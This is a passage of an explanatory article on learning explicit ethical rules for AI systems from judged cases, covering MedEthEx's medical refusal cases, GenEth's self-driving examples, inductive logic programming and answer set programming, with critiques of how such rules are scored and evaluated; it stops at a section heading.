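# Learning Ethical Rules for AI Systems from Examples, and How the Learned Rules Are Evaluated

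## What is an ethical rule set, and why learn one from examples?

An ethical rule set is a list of explicit, readable conditions that determine which action is right, wrong or preferable. Programmers can write the rules by hand and build them into an AI system. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people, have also built programs that learn the rules from examples. Each example is a situation for which somebody has already judged the right course. An early program, from 2006, learned from four medical cases. Recent ones use language models and thousands of recorded human choices.

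In one of the four medical cases, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. A program has to recommend whether the doctor should accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) holds that the doctor should accept it, because the patient is a competent adult and his decision is fully autonomous. He understands what he is giving up, and his choice is not driven by outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fear.

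A *case* is a described situation together with a judgement of which action in it is right or better, so the refusal and the verdict "accept" make one case. The program receives only the situation's *features*, the few properties that somebody has decided to record. Anderson and colleagues record three *duties*, which an action can satisfy or violate to a degree: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, in that order, and accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. These six numbers leave out the man's religion. A *rule* attaches a judgement to conditions on the features, for instance "try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it will lead to harm". A rule set consists of one or more such rules.

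A neural network could also learn to answer "accept" here, but what it learned would be stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as conditions. Delphi, a 2021 prototype, answers moral questions about everyday life in this way. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), reports that Delphi's answers matched human judgements with high accuracy, but that critics found some of them inconsistent or offensive and could change an answer by rewording the question. A doctor who disagrees with a rule set's verdict can find the condition that produced it and dispute that condition, which isn't possible with Delphi. However, Delphi accepts situations described in plain words, while a rule set can use only the features its designers chose.

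### Written by hand, learned, or both

Researchers usually classify methods for giving machines ethics as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) traces this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others.

In a top-down approach, people write the ethics into the machine. One group, for example, gave an aircraft ranked rules that forbid it to damage itself or hit people, hardware or manned planes. Anyone can read and check such rules. But *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the designer must decide beforehand which rules to include, and that a machine that depends on them handles situations the designer didn't foresee badly.

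A bottom-up system starts from examples of judgement or behaviour, without being given a theory. Delphi is a bottom-up system, and so is a small neural network from 2006 that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable.

In a hybrid, people supply part of the structure and the program learns the rest from examples. In MedEthEx, the 2006 medical program, the duties come from ethical theory and the program learns how they trade off. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, did something similar for customer service. They listed three properties that a reply to a customer might have (it lacks supporting evidence, it spreads a false belief, it exploits emotions), and their program revised its definition of "unethical" as it received judged replies one at a time. Zhong and colleagues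 admit that the borders between the categories depend on who draws them. Still, most learned rule sets are hybrids, so part of the ethics in them is handwritten. The program can't learn a rule about a feature that the designers left off the list, however many examples it is given.

### Why learn the rules at all?

The philosophical reason comes from W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, rejected the idea that a single principle explains why right acts are right. People stand under several duties at once, and Ross listed seven kinds:

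- fidelity, which includes keeping promises
- reparation for past wrongs
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence, or doing good to others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

These are *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but another duty can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could instead help the victims of an accident, has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help. Ross thought the duty to help was stronger. He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five basic duties, because Ross went on to include justice and self-improvement under beneficence.

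Ross's list of duties comes without a procedure for resolving conflicts between them. He held that the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to do them good, but he denied that any principle tells us how to judge a whole act from the duties that apply to it. He compared that judgment to judging the beauty of a poem. The American political philosopher John Rawls later complained that a view of this sort is only half a conception. Anderson and colleagues add that if intuition settles every conflict, people can rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They propose learning the missing procedure from cases on which ethicists agree. Ross would probably have resisted, since he saw the absence of a formula as a fact about moral knowledge and not a gap in the theory. A program that fits the agreed cases doesn't refute him, because ethicists often disagree about the conflicts that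 trouble people most.

A rule with separate conditions can reproduce the verdicts in both the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case below, but adding up the duty scores on this scale cannot, whatever positive weights the duties are given. Equal weights already get the antibiotic case wrong, since trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2. Unequal weights can get that case right, but not the chemotherapy case as well. In that case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. Anderson and colleagues judge that the doctor should try again, and they score trying again +1, +1, −1 and accepting −1, −1, +1. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), and the chemotherapy verdict requires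 *h* + *g* > *a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive.

Learning from examples also helps in practice because codes of conduct are too abstract to apply as they stand. A company may require its staff to be honest without specifying whether an appeal to a customer's fear breaks that requirement. Dyoub and colleagues count deliberate manipulation through fear or sadness as a violation, and they teach the program this with judged examples. Human professions use judged examples in much the same way. According to Zhong and colleagues, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers analysed and published 400 scenarios on matters such as gifts and plagiarism, with the relevant parts of the code and a recommendation for each.

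Experts may also find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind the judgement. MedEthEx relies on this. Its training module prompts an ethicist to score the duties and name the right action, without having to formulate a principle. Ross gives the idea some support, since he thought that people first recognise a reason to keep a particular promise, and only later the general duty to keep promises. But he also thought that the general duties are certain, while a verdict on what to do when duties conflict in a particular case is never more than probable opinion. Learning from cases uses these less certain verdicts as data. Anderson and colleagues reduce the risk of learning from mistaken verdicts by using only cases with a consensus, but this leaves their method without data on cases where there is none.

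### Moving between cases and principles

Anderson and colleagues model their procedure on Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed gathering the considered judgements of competent people, meaning judgements that they make with the facts in hand, with nothing to gain, and without consciously applying a theory, and then looking for principles that would reproduce those judgements case by case. Such principles can fail by yielding no judgement on some case, or by yielding one that conflicts with the judges'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls named the mature method *reflective equilibrium* in 1971. In that version, one can revise either the principles or the judgements to make them agree. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that a lie to save a life is fine, has to give up one of the two beliefs.

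MedEthEx carries out about half of this. The program abstracts a principle from the ethicists' verdicts and refines it where it fails on further cases, but it has no step in which an ethicist can withdraw a verdict because it conflicts with a good principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls an equilibrium *narrow* if it fits principles to initial judgements with only minor changes, and *wide* if it also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories. Rawls endorsed the wide kind. A principle that a program has fitted to cases therefore has less support than the phrase "reflective equilibrium" suggests.

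### What it means to fit the cases

To learn when a doctor should try again, a program needs two kinds of examples. A *positive example* is a case where trying again is right, and a *negative example* is one where it is wrong. A rule *covers* an example if the example meets the rule's conditions. A rule set is *complete* on its training cases if its rules together cover every positive example, and *consistent* if none of its rules covers a negative example. Three patients from Anderson and colleagues' paper show the difference.

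| The patient refuses | Fully autonomous? | Harm if the doctor accepts? | Try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic, on religious grounds | yes | severe | no (negative) |
| relief for a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | no | none | no (negative) |
| chemotherapy, believing he has no cancer | no | some | yes (positive) |

The rule "try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous" is complete because it covers the cancer patient, but inconsistent because it also covers the man who believed the rumour. "Try again if severe harm threatens" is neither complete nor consistent. "Try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and some harm threatens" is both complete and consistent.

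The rule is complete and consistent on these three cases, but it would miss a fourth patient, whose depression leads him to refuse safe surgery that would transform his life. Anderson and colleagues judge that the doctor should try again, but the rule doesn't apply because no harm threatens him. The examples also fit more than one rule. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) notes that infinitely many hypotheses can sometimes explain the same examples. If the table had a column for diagnosis, "try again if the patient has cancer" would fit all three patients. Anderson and colleagues also apply "consistent" and "complete" to whole ethical theories, with much stricter meanings. A consistent theory never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances, and a complete one gives an answer in any dilemma a person might face.

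*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that automates the search for such rules. The user supplies background knowledge *B* along with the positive and negative examples, and the program looks for a hypothesis *H*, a set of logical rules. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) states the two requirements formally, with ⊨ for "entails":

- complete: *H* ∪ *B* ⊨ *e* for every positive example *e*
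- consistent: *H* ∪ *B* ⊭ *e* for every negative example *e*

The ILP system Aleph, for instance, starts its search by picking a positive example and building the most specific rule that entails it. For the cancer patient, that rule would include every recorded detail that the user allows in a rule. Aleph then searches more general versions of the rule for the one with the best score, adds it to the hypothesis, removes the positive examples it covers, and repeats the process until no positive examples remain.

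All this works neatly because the examples contain so little. A *toy scenario* is a small artificial situation whose options and relevant features the designer has fixed in advance. The refusal dilemma has two actions, three duties and 18 possible cases. A real doctor could also wait a day or look for another drug that the patient would accept. The Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars facing unavoidable accidents, collected over 40 million decisions, but its scenarios are also toys, each with two options and varying along nine factors. Nallur observes that researchers often count an implementation as successful if it resolves such a dilemma in a particular way. In 1951, Rawls set a stricter standard for evidence, excluding judgements on hypothetical cases and preferring conflicts that are likely to arise in ordinary life.

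### From logic programs to language models

In the 2000s, systems such as MedEthEx learned from a small number of examples supplied by experts. Its successor, GenEth, extended the approach to other domains. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature up to 2020 and found 48 ethical machines of all kinds. By then, some researchers had turned to the public for judgements. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and others that used ILP to extract principles from survey answers about dilemmas in which values conflict.

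Large collections of text came next, including SCRUPLES, with 32,000 real-life situations, and Moral Stories, with 12,000 short narratives by crowd workers. Delphi learned from a corpus that its developers compiled from existing datasets. Zhong and colleagues still call ILP the most prominent hybrid method, though they list only three works under it. Most of the purely bottom-up supervised systems in their survey are neural networks, which makes them hard to interpret.

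Newer methods return to readable rules by using a language model to turn people's recorded choices into a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language meant to guide or explain a model's judgements. Inverse Constitutional AI is one such method. These principles do not need a fixed list of features, but there is also no exact test for whether a principle covers a case. For example, deciding whether "prefer the more honest answer" applies to a given pair of answers takes judgement.

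The field has no agreed way to test these systems, and Zhong and colleagues found no standard metric. Many researchers set their own criteria and run experiments on scenarios they design themselves, and some publish no evaluation.

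## How can a program learn a principle from a few judged cases?

Anderson and colleagues had MedEthEx learn a single relation, *supersedes*(A, B), which is true when action A is ethically preferable to action B. For a new patient, the program tests whether trying again supersedes accepting the refusal, and then tests the reverse. Training finds conditions on the duty scores that make the relation true for the right pairs and false for the wrong ones.

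### Four patients

The duties come from a bioethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who list four. Anderson and colleagues dropped justice and kept the other three. For avoiding harm, an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe preventable harm, −1 if it will probably lead to some preventable harm, 0 if it will have no effect either way, +1 if it will probably prevent some harm, and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. The scale for doing good is similar but concerns the patient's quality of life. Respect for autonomy takes only three values in this dilemma. Trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

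Accepting the patient's refusal would allow any harm that trying again would prevent, so the two actions have opposite scores on harm, and likewise on doing good. Three things can therefore vary: the harm at stake (none, some or severe), the possible improvement in the patient's life (none, some or large), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This gives 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2).

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of these cases. They based the verdicts on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the intuitions of their team's ethicist. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

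| The patient refuses | Trying again | Accepting | Right action | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic, on religious grounds | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| relief for a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| chemotherapy, believing he has no cancer | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
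| surgery to remove a growth on his face, because of depression | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column shows the *differences*, calculated by subtracting the wrong action's score on each duty from the right action's score. A positive number means the duty favours the right action. For the antibiotic, two duties strongly favour trying again, but autonomy outweighs them.

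These four triples are the positive examples. Anderson and colleagues made the negative examples by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign and gives (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). The program therefore trains on eight examples that come from only four judgements by the ethicists.

### The principle MedEthEx learned

The program found four clauses, each of which sets a lower bound on all three differences. One action supersedes another if at least one clause holds. Differences run from −4 to 4, so a bound of −4 excludes nothing. The names in the first column are only labels.

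| Clause | Harm difference at least | Good difference at least | Autonomy difference at least | Training case behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomy clause | −4 | −4 | 3 | antibiotic |
| low-stakes clause | −1 | −3 | −1 | rumour |
| harm clause | 1 | −4 | −2 | chemotherapy |
| benefit clause | −4 | 3 | −2 | surgery |

Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large improvement in the patient's life. The −2 in the harm and benefit clauses expresses the autonomy condition. Trying again scores two points below accepting on autonomy when the refusal isn't fully autonomous and three points below when it is, so a fully autonomous refusal fails both clauses.

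A patient who wasn't in the training set is confused by pain and refuses a blood thinner that would probably prevent a stroke but wouldn't improve his daily life. Trying again to persuade him scores (+2, 0, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−2, 0, +1), so the difference in favour of trying again is (4, 0, −2). The harm clause holds, because 4 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2. The difference in favour of accepting is (−4, 0, 2), and every clause fails. So the program recommends trying again.

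Anderson and colleagues stress that four training cases were enough to learn a principle that also covers the other 14. But most of those 14 verdicts follow from the training cases by common sense. If an action is right in one case, it should also be right wherever it compares at least as well with the alternative on every duty. For example, a doctor who should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient should also accept one that risks less. Eight of the 14 verdicts follow in this way from the antibiotic case, three from the chemotherapy case and one from the rumour case. The learning algorithm had to extrapolate only for the blood-thinner patient and a similar patient facing milder harm.

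Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that harming people weighs more than failing to do them good, since any harm justifies trying again but a lost benefit does so only if it is large. No training case shows that harm alone is enough, because the chemotherapy patient faces both harm and a lost benefit. The learned principle requires only the harm because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, their program selects clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. A principle that required both some harm and some lost benefit, or else a large lost benefit, would fit the four patients equally well and wouldn't support Ross's view.

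Within the 18 cases the four clauses never prefer both actions at once, although they can outside them.

### GenEth starts without a list of duties

Anderson and colleagues chose MedEthEx's duties and scales before training began. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that begins with neither, and a longer journal article, *GenEth* (2018), followed. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions and adds judged cases one by one, naming the ethically relevant features of each case and the degree to which each action has them. The program infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is absent from the right action or present in the wrong one.

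A principle in GenEth has the same form as the four clauses above, for any number of duties. With *n* duties and *m* clauses, action *a*₁ is preferable to action *a*₂ if

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙₘ)

where Δ*d*ᵢ is *a*₁'s score on duty *i* minus *a*₂'s, and each *v* is a lower bound that the program has to find. It searches from the general to the specific:

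1. Set every bound to its lowest possible value, so that the principle covers every case, positive or negative.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this loses a positive case, add a new clause with the lowest possible bounds. Raise them until the clause covers no negative case but still covers at least one of the lost positives.
4. Repeat until the clauses together cover every positive case.

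Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another, clear lane. The ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on these features, and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1). Leaving the driver in charge is right, so subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver in charge gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2). Subtracting in the other order gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2).

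Scores between −1 and 1 give differences between −2 and 2, so the program starts with the bounds (−2, −2, −2), which both cases satisfy. Raising the autonomy bound by one step excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one, so the principle becomes (−2, −2, −1). The autonomy bound stops at −1, even though the only positive case has a difference of 2, because GenEth makes a clause only as strict as it must be to exclude the negative cases.

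In the second case, a driver wanders in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is right, which gives a positive case of (0, 2, −2) and a negative case of (0, −2, 2). GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2) with two positive and two negative cases. Raising the lane bound to −1 excludes (0, −2, 2), and raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes (0, 0, −2). The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), still covers the driver who changed lanes, but it has lost the wandering driver, whose case has an autonomy difference of −2. The program therefore opens a new clause and raises its lane bound to 1. Both negative cases fall short of that, and the wandering driver's case, with a lane difference of 2, passes. The principle after two cases is

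((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)).

Four more cases add two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The differences below are in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm.

| Situation | Right action | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| The driver wanders in and out of the lane | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
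| The driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| The driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| The driver goes far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| The driver is about to hit a pedestrian and hasn't braked | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

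The hospital case changes nothing, because the principle from the first two cases already covers it. The hay case forces a change. Its negative version, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), meets both conditions of the clause for the driver who changed lanes, so GenEth has to add a bound on harm there. It also needs a new clause, about collisions, to cover the positive version. From all six cases the program arrives at five clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences satisfy any of these:

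- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson paraphrase this principle as a concern for staying in lane and avoiding collisions and harm, and a rule against speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The principle is complete and consistent on its training cases.

It's easy to find a case where the learned principle contradicts itself. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control would score +1 on staying in lane, −1 on autonomy and −2 on preventing harm, while leaving the driver in charge would score −1, +1 and +2. The lane clause makes taking control preferable because it scores 2 higher on staying in lane. The harm clause makes leaving the driver in charge preferable because it scores 4 higher on preventing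 harm. The lane clause has no condition on harm because no training case involved a conflict between staying in lane and somebody's safety.

Anderson and Anderson concede that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding the case with the child would repair the lane clause, and the program's help system can suggest what type of case to add next. But the scales for the five duties allow 18,225 combinations of differences, and the six cases and their mirror images cover 12 of them.

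The gap matters if a machine is to act on the principle. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) propose that a machine use such a principle to sort its possible actions by ethical preference and then carry out the best one. The machine can't sort two actions if each is preferable to the other under the principle.

### When two verdicts conflict

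GenEth uses contradictions to detect when its features or scales are too coarse. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. When the program finds two such cases with opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to change one of the verdicts, add a feature that separates the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature.

Two of MedEthEx's patients show why a scale might need widening. If the scale for doing good ran only from −1 to +1, the man who believed the rumour and the man with the growth on his face would have identical scores: (0, +1, −1) for trying again and (0, −1, +1) for accepting. The ethicists want the doctor to accept the first man's refusal of symptom relief but challenge the second man's refusal of surgery, and no rule based on these scores, whatever its form, could give both answers. Widening the scale to ±2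 lets the ethicists record that surgery would change the second man's whole life, while the medication would only relieve the symptoms of a virus.

A missing feature causes the same problem. Without "preventing imminent harm", the only difference between taking over and leaving the driver in charge would be in autonomy, which favours leaving the driver in charge. This would be true both for a driver about to hit a pedestrian and for one moving into a clear lane, yet the car should take over only from the first.

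GenEth comes closer to reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx did because its users can edit and delete cases, and the program alerts them when two verdicts contradict each other. However, it can't determine whether one of the verdicts is a mistake. An ethicist who wants to keep both can nearly always find some difference between two real situations and enter it as a feature, which removes the contradiction whether or not the feature deserves any moral weight. The program also can't detect a wrong verdict that conflicts with nothing entered so far.

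### Would another method do as well?

One reason Anderson and Anderson give for preferring ILP is that their earlier work had shown that no fixed weight for each duty could capture how the duties interact. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases rule out positive weights, but only on the scale that Anderson and colleagues chose. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, with every other score unchanged, and that the weights were 4 for avoiding harm, 2 for doing good and 3 for autonomy. For the antibiotic, trying again would total 9 and accepting would total 12, so the doctor should accept. For the chemotherapy, trying again would total 3 and accepting would total −3, so the doctor should try again. With these numbers, the weighted sum gives the same verdict as the learned principle in all 18 cases.

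The definition of the scale doesn't rule out +8. Anderson and colleagues define the values by description ("believes that the patient's decision is fully autonomous") and give no reason why the value for a fully autonomous refusal should be exactly one point above the value for one that isn't fully autonomous. The clauses have an advantage over weights because they only compare differences with thresholds, so they can adapt to an awkward scale. That's a good practical reason to use them, but it doesn't show that the duties relate in a way that weights can't express.

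A weighted sum can reproduce all six verdicts in the driving cases without any clauses, using weights of 1 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm. The same weights also leave the driver in charge when the driver swerves to miss the child, a case the learned principle can't decide. This was partly luck, since a much heavier weight on lane-keeping would also fit the six cases but would steer the car back towards the child. Whatever its weights, though, a weighted sum can never rank each of two actions above the other, which a set of separate clauses can do.

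Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests, also produce readable rules. Anderson and Anderson report that a rule taken from a tree trained on the driving cases covered fewer cases outside the training set than GenEth's principle did and was harder to understand. But covering more cases helps only if the verdicts on them are right, and the lane clause covers so many because it leaves out harm.

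Their case against support vector machines is stronger. These programs separate positive from negative examples with a boundary that can be curved, and the boundary is almost useless as an explanation. Anderson and Anderson note that other programs can extract rules from such a boundary, but that these rules may overlap, leave gaps, or require setting aside some training cases, which is impractical with only six cases. The complaint about overlap also applies to GenEth, since the hay case satisfies both the collision clause and the harm clause.

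The best argument for GenEth is probably that its decisions can be traced to the cases it learned from. When a clause decides what the car does, Anderson and Anderson can find the case that produced the clause and justify the decision by analogy. For example, they can say that the car took over because ethicists agreed it should take over from a driver who was wandering between lanes. A passenger who rejects the analogy then knows what to dispute. Weights learned from all six cases together can't be traced back to a single case in this way.

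### How much of the ethics is in the scores?

*Supersedes* is a relation between triples of numbers, and people supply the numbers. EthEl is the Andersons' robot for reminding elderly patients to take their medication. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, an essay on EthEl, questions whether the robot can be credited with discovering the principle, given how its makers built it. The essay calls the setting of the initial values "a critical and controversial matter" and says that the rival system it proposes would face the same problem.

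In the antibiotic case, changing one score changes the program's recommendation. Anderson and colleagues count the refusal as fully autonomous because they don't regard a long-standing religious belief as an irrational fear or as a value that will probably change. A health worker who regarded the belief as an irrational fear would score acceptance at +1 instead of +2. The difference in favour of trying again would then be (4, 4, −2), the harm clause would hold, and the program would recommend trying again. The learned principle is the same in both cases. Whoever enters the score decides, before the program runs, whether this kind of faith is a reason for refusing or an irrational fear.

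MedEthEx gives its users some help with this by asking questions about the patient and converting the answers into scores. The conversion relies on knowledge that the designers took from ethicists and wrote in by hand. The learned part of the system therefore depends on a handwritten part that makes finer distinctions than the four clauses do.

GenEth's scores also have to reflect time and probability. Anderson and Anderson call these "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature but don't belong in the principle. If harm is unlikely, or won't come for another hour, some other component has to adjust the harm score accordingly. A machine acting on its own would have to produce such scores for every action it considers. In the hospital case, the car can detect only that the driver is speeding and has set the navigation system for a hospital. The scores are those of an emergency, but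 a driver who is merely late for visiting hours would get the same ones.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons lack an adequate account of autonomy to guide the scoring. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will please the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the gain. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the wrong done to the manager shouldn't depend on how many people profit from it.

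The arithmetic in this example doesn't match how the learned principles work. They don't add up benefits across people or duties, and in MedEthEx the number of people affected is only one of the factors behind a duty's score, which can't exceed +2. A bound on the autonomy difference can protect the manager no matter how many shareholders there are, just as the autonomy clause protects the antibiotic patient no matter what the doctor could achieve by pressuring him. But Hooker and Kim are right that the method doesn't explain what makes one violation of autonomy worse than another. They quote the Andersons as saying that ethicists' intuitions supplied both the verdicts and the degrees to which actions satisfy or violate the duties. If those intuitions are biased, the bias enters both the description of the case and the verdict, and a principle that fits them perfectly won't reveal it.

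The choice of scales can also make a duty look absolute. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson rejects any fixed ranking of duties and holds that a stronger duty can override any of them. Yet in MedEthEx's dilemma, no other duty ever overrides respect for a fully autonomous refusal. The worst outcome on the scales is severe harm to the patient, and the ethicists had already judged in the antibiotic case that autonomy outweighs it. If the man's infection were contagious, many ethicists would probably hesitate, but none of the three scores covers harm to the people he might infect. A GenEth user could add a feature for harm to others once somebody had thought to enter a case that depended on it.

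## How are rules with exceptions learned?

Many moral rules have exceptions. For example, doctors should accept a patient's fully autonomous refusal of treatment, but a contagious infection could be an exception. Similarly, people should tell the truth, keep their promises and leave other people's property alone, unless unusual circumstances make it right to do otherwise. Logicians call a rule that normally holds but has exceptions a *default rule*. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) treats it as common understanding that ethical rules are default rules.

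The clauses that MedEthEx and GenEth learn compare scores on every duty, so someone has to determine how much harm is at stake before the program can reach a verdict. A default rule would instead let the program reach a verdict while facts are still missing, and a later fact could overturn that verdict. People often reason this way. For example, they set out to keep a promise without first checking whether anyone along the way needs rescuing.

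### How a program handles "unless"

*Answer set programming* (ASP) is a logic programming language that can express such rules. A rule in ASP has the form

*H* ← *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ, not *A*ₘ₊₁, …, not *A*ₙ

and makes *H* true if *A*₁ to *A*ₘ are all true and the program has no grounds for any of the conditions that follow a "not". Programmers call this "not" *negation as failure*, because "not *X*" holds whenever the program fails to derive *X*. Nobody has to prove that *X* is false.

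Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, use the example of a sales chatbot that recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight. They consider this unethical unless the company has a verified scientific certificate for the claim. With slightly shortened names, their rules are:

unethical(*A*) ← answer(*A*), claim(*A*), not certificate(*A*)

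ethical(*A*) ← answer(*A*), not unethical(*A*)

Suppose first that the program has only two facts about a reply *r*, answer(*r*) and claim(*r*). No fact or rule yields certificate(*r*), so "not certificate(*r*)" holds. All the conditions of the first rule are true, so the program derives unethical(*r*).

Adding the fact certificate(*r*) makes "not certificate(*r*)" fail. No other rule yields unethical(*r*), so "not unethical(*r*)" is true, and the second rule gives ethical(*r*).

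Adding the extra fact removed a conclusion. This can't happen in classical logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so logicians call ASP *non-monotonic*. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If a programmer replaced the fact with the rule "certificate(*A*) ← document(*A*), not forged(*A*)", evidence of a forgery would restore the first verdict.

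The second rule is also a default. It makes every reply ethical unless another rule makes it unethical. If the chatbot insulted a customer, the insult would count as ethical, because neither rule mentions insults.

ASP also doesn't determine which of two duties is the exception to the other. In Ross's example of the promise and the accident, a program could contain the rules "keep the promise unless you help the victims" and "help the victims unless you keep the promise". It then has two *answer sets*, or collections of conclusions that fit the rules equally well. In one the person keeps the promise, and in the other the person helps. Somebody still has to specify that helping is the exception here, either by writing it down or by giving a learning program cases that imply it.

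### Filling the gaps in a company's code

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a company's promise that all its correspondence will be "easy to understand, professional and accurate", and ask how anyone could define that precisely. In their approach, people write the clear parts of the ethical code, such as "an incorrect answer is unethical", into the program's background knowledge by hand. The program then learns the missing detailed rules from replies that somebody has judged.

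Some researchers doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to +2, as the Andersons do, so their programs record each fact as true or false. This avoids arguments over whether a refusal deserves +1 or +2. But it also loses differences of degree, so the programs classify both a harmless exaggeration and a dangerous lie as "unethical".

In their first example, a customer asks about a product and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly, which Dyoub and colleagues consider irrelevant to the question and a breach of honesty. An ILP system called XHAIL receives five judged replies, three unethical and two acceptable, and works in three steps:

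1. It lists the conclusions that need explaining, here that three particular replies are unethical.
2. For each of these replies, it builds the most specific rule that its user allows. All three replies use a sensitive slogan and none is relevant, so each rule has these two conditions.
3. It replaces the particular reply with a variable, and deletes as many conditions and rules as it can without misjudging an example.

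The learned rule is that a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and isn't relevant. The designers defined "isn't relevant" by hand, using negation as failure, and put it on the list of conditions that a rule may contain.

In these five examples, both acceptable replies are relevant and free of slogans, while the other three are irrelevant and contain slogans. Either condition alone separates the two groups, so a program that prefers short rules should have dropped one. More importantly, none of the examples contains a relevant slogan, so no judged case supports the exception "unless it is relevant", even though it may be sensible.

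Dyoub and colleagues then add two situations, both of which they judge unethical. In one, an employee gives a client's information to another without checking that the second client is allowed to have it. In the other, a customer mentions a competitor's cheaper product, and the employee replies truthfully that the competitor uses substandard materials. The program learns a rule for each situation, and the rule about competitors has no exception. If the substandard material were a flammable fabric in children's pyjamas, the program would still classify the employee's warning as unethical, because the training cases didn't include a warning that somebody needed.

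The only reported measurements are running times, 1.7 seconds for the first rule and 9.4 seconds for all three. The reported results include no test on replies outside the training set.

### Revising a rule one case at a time

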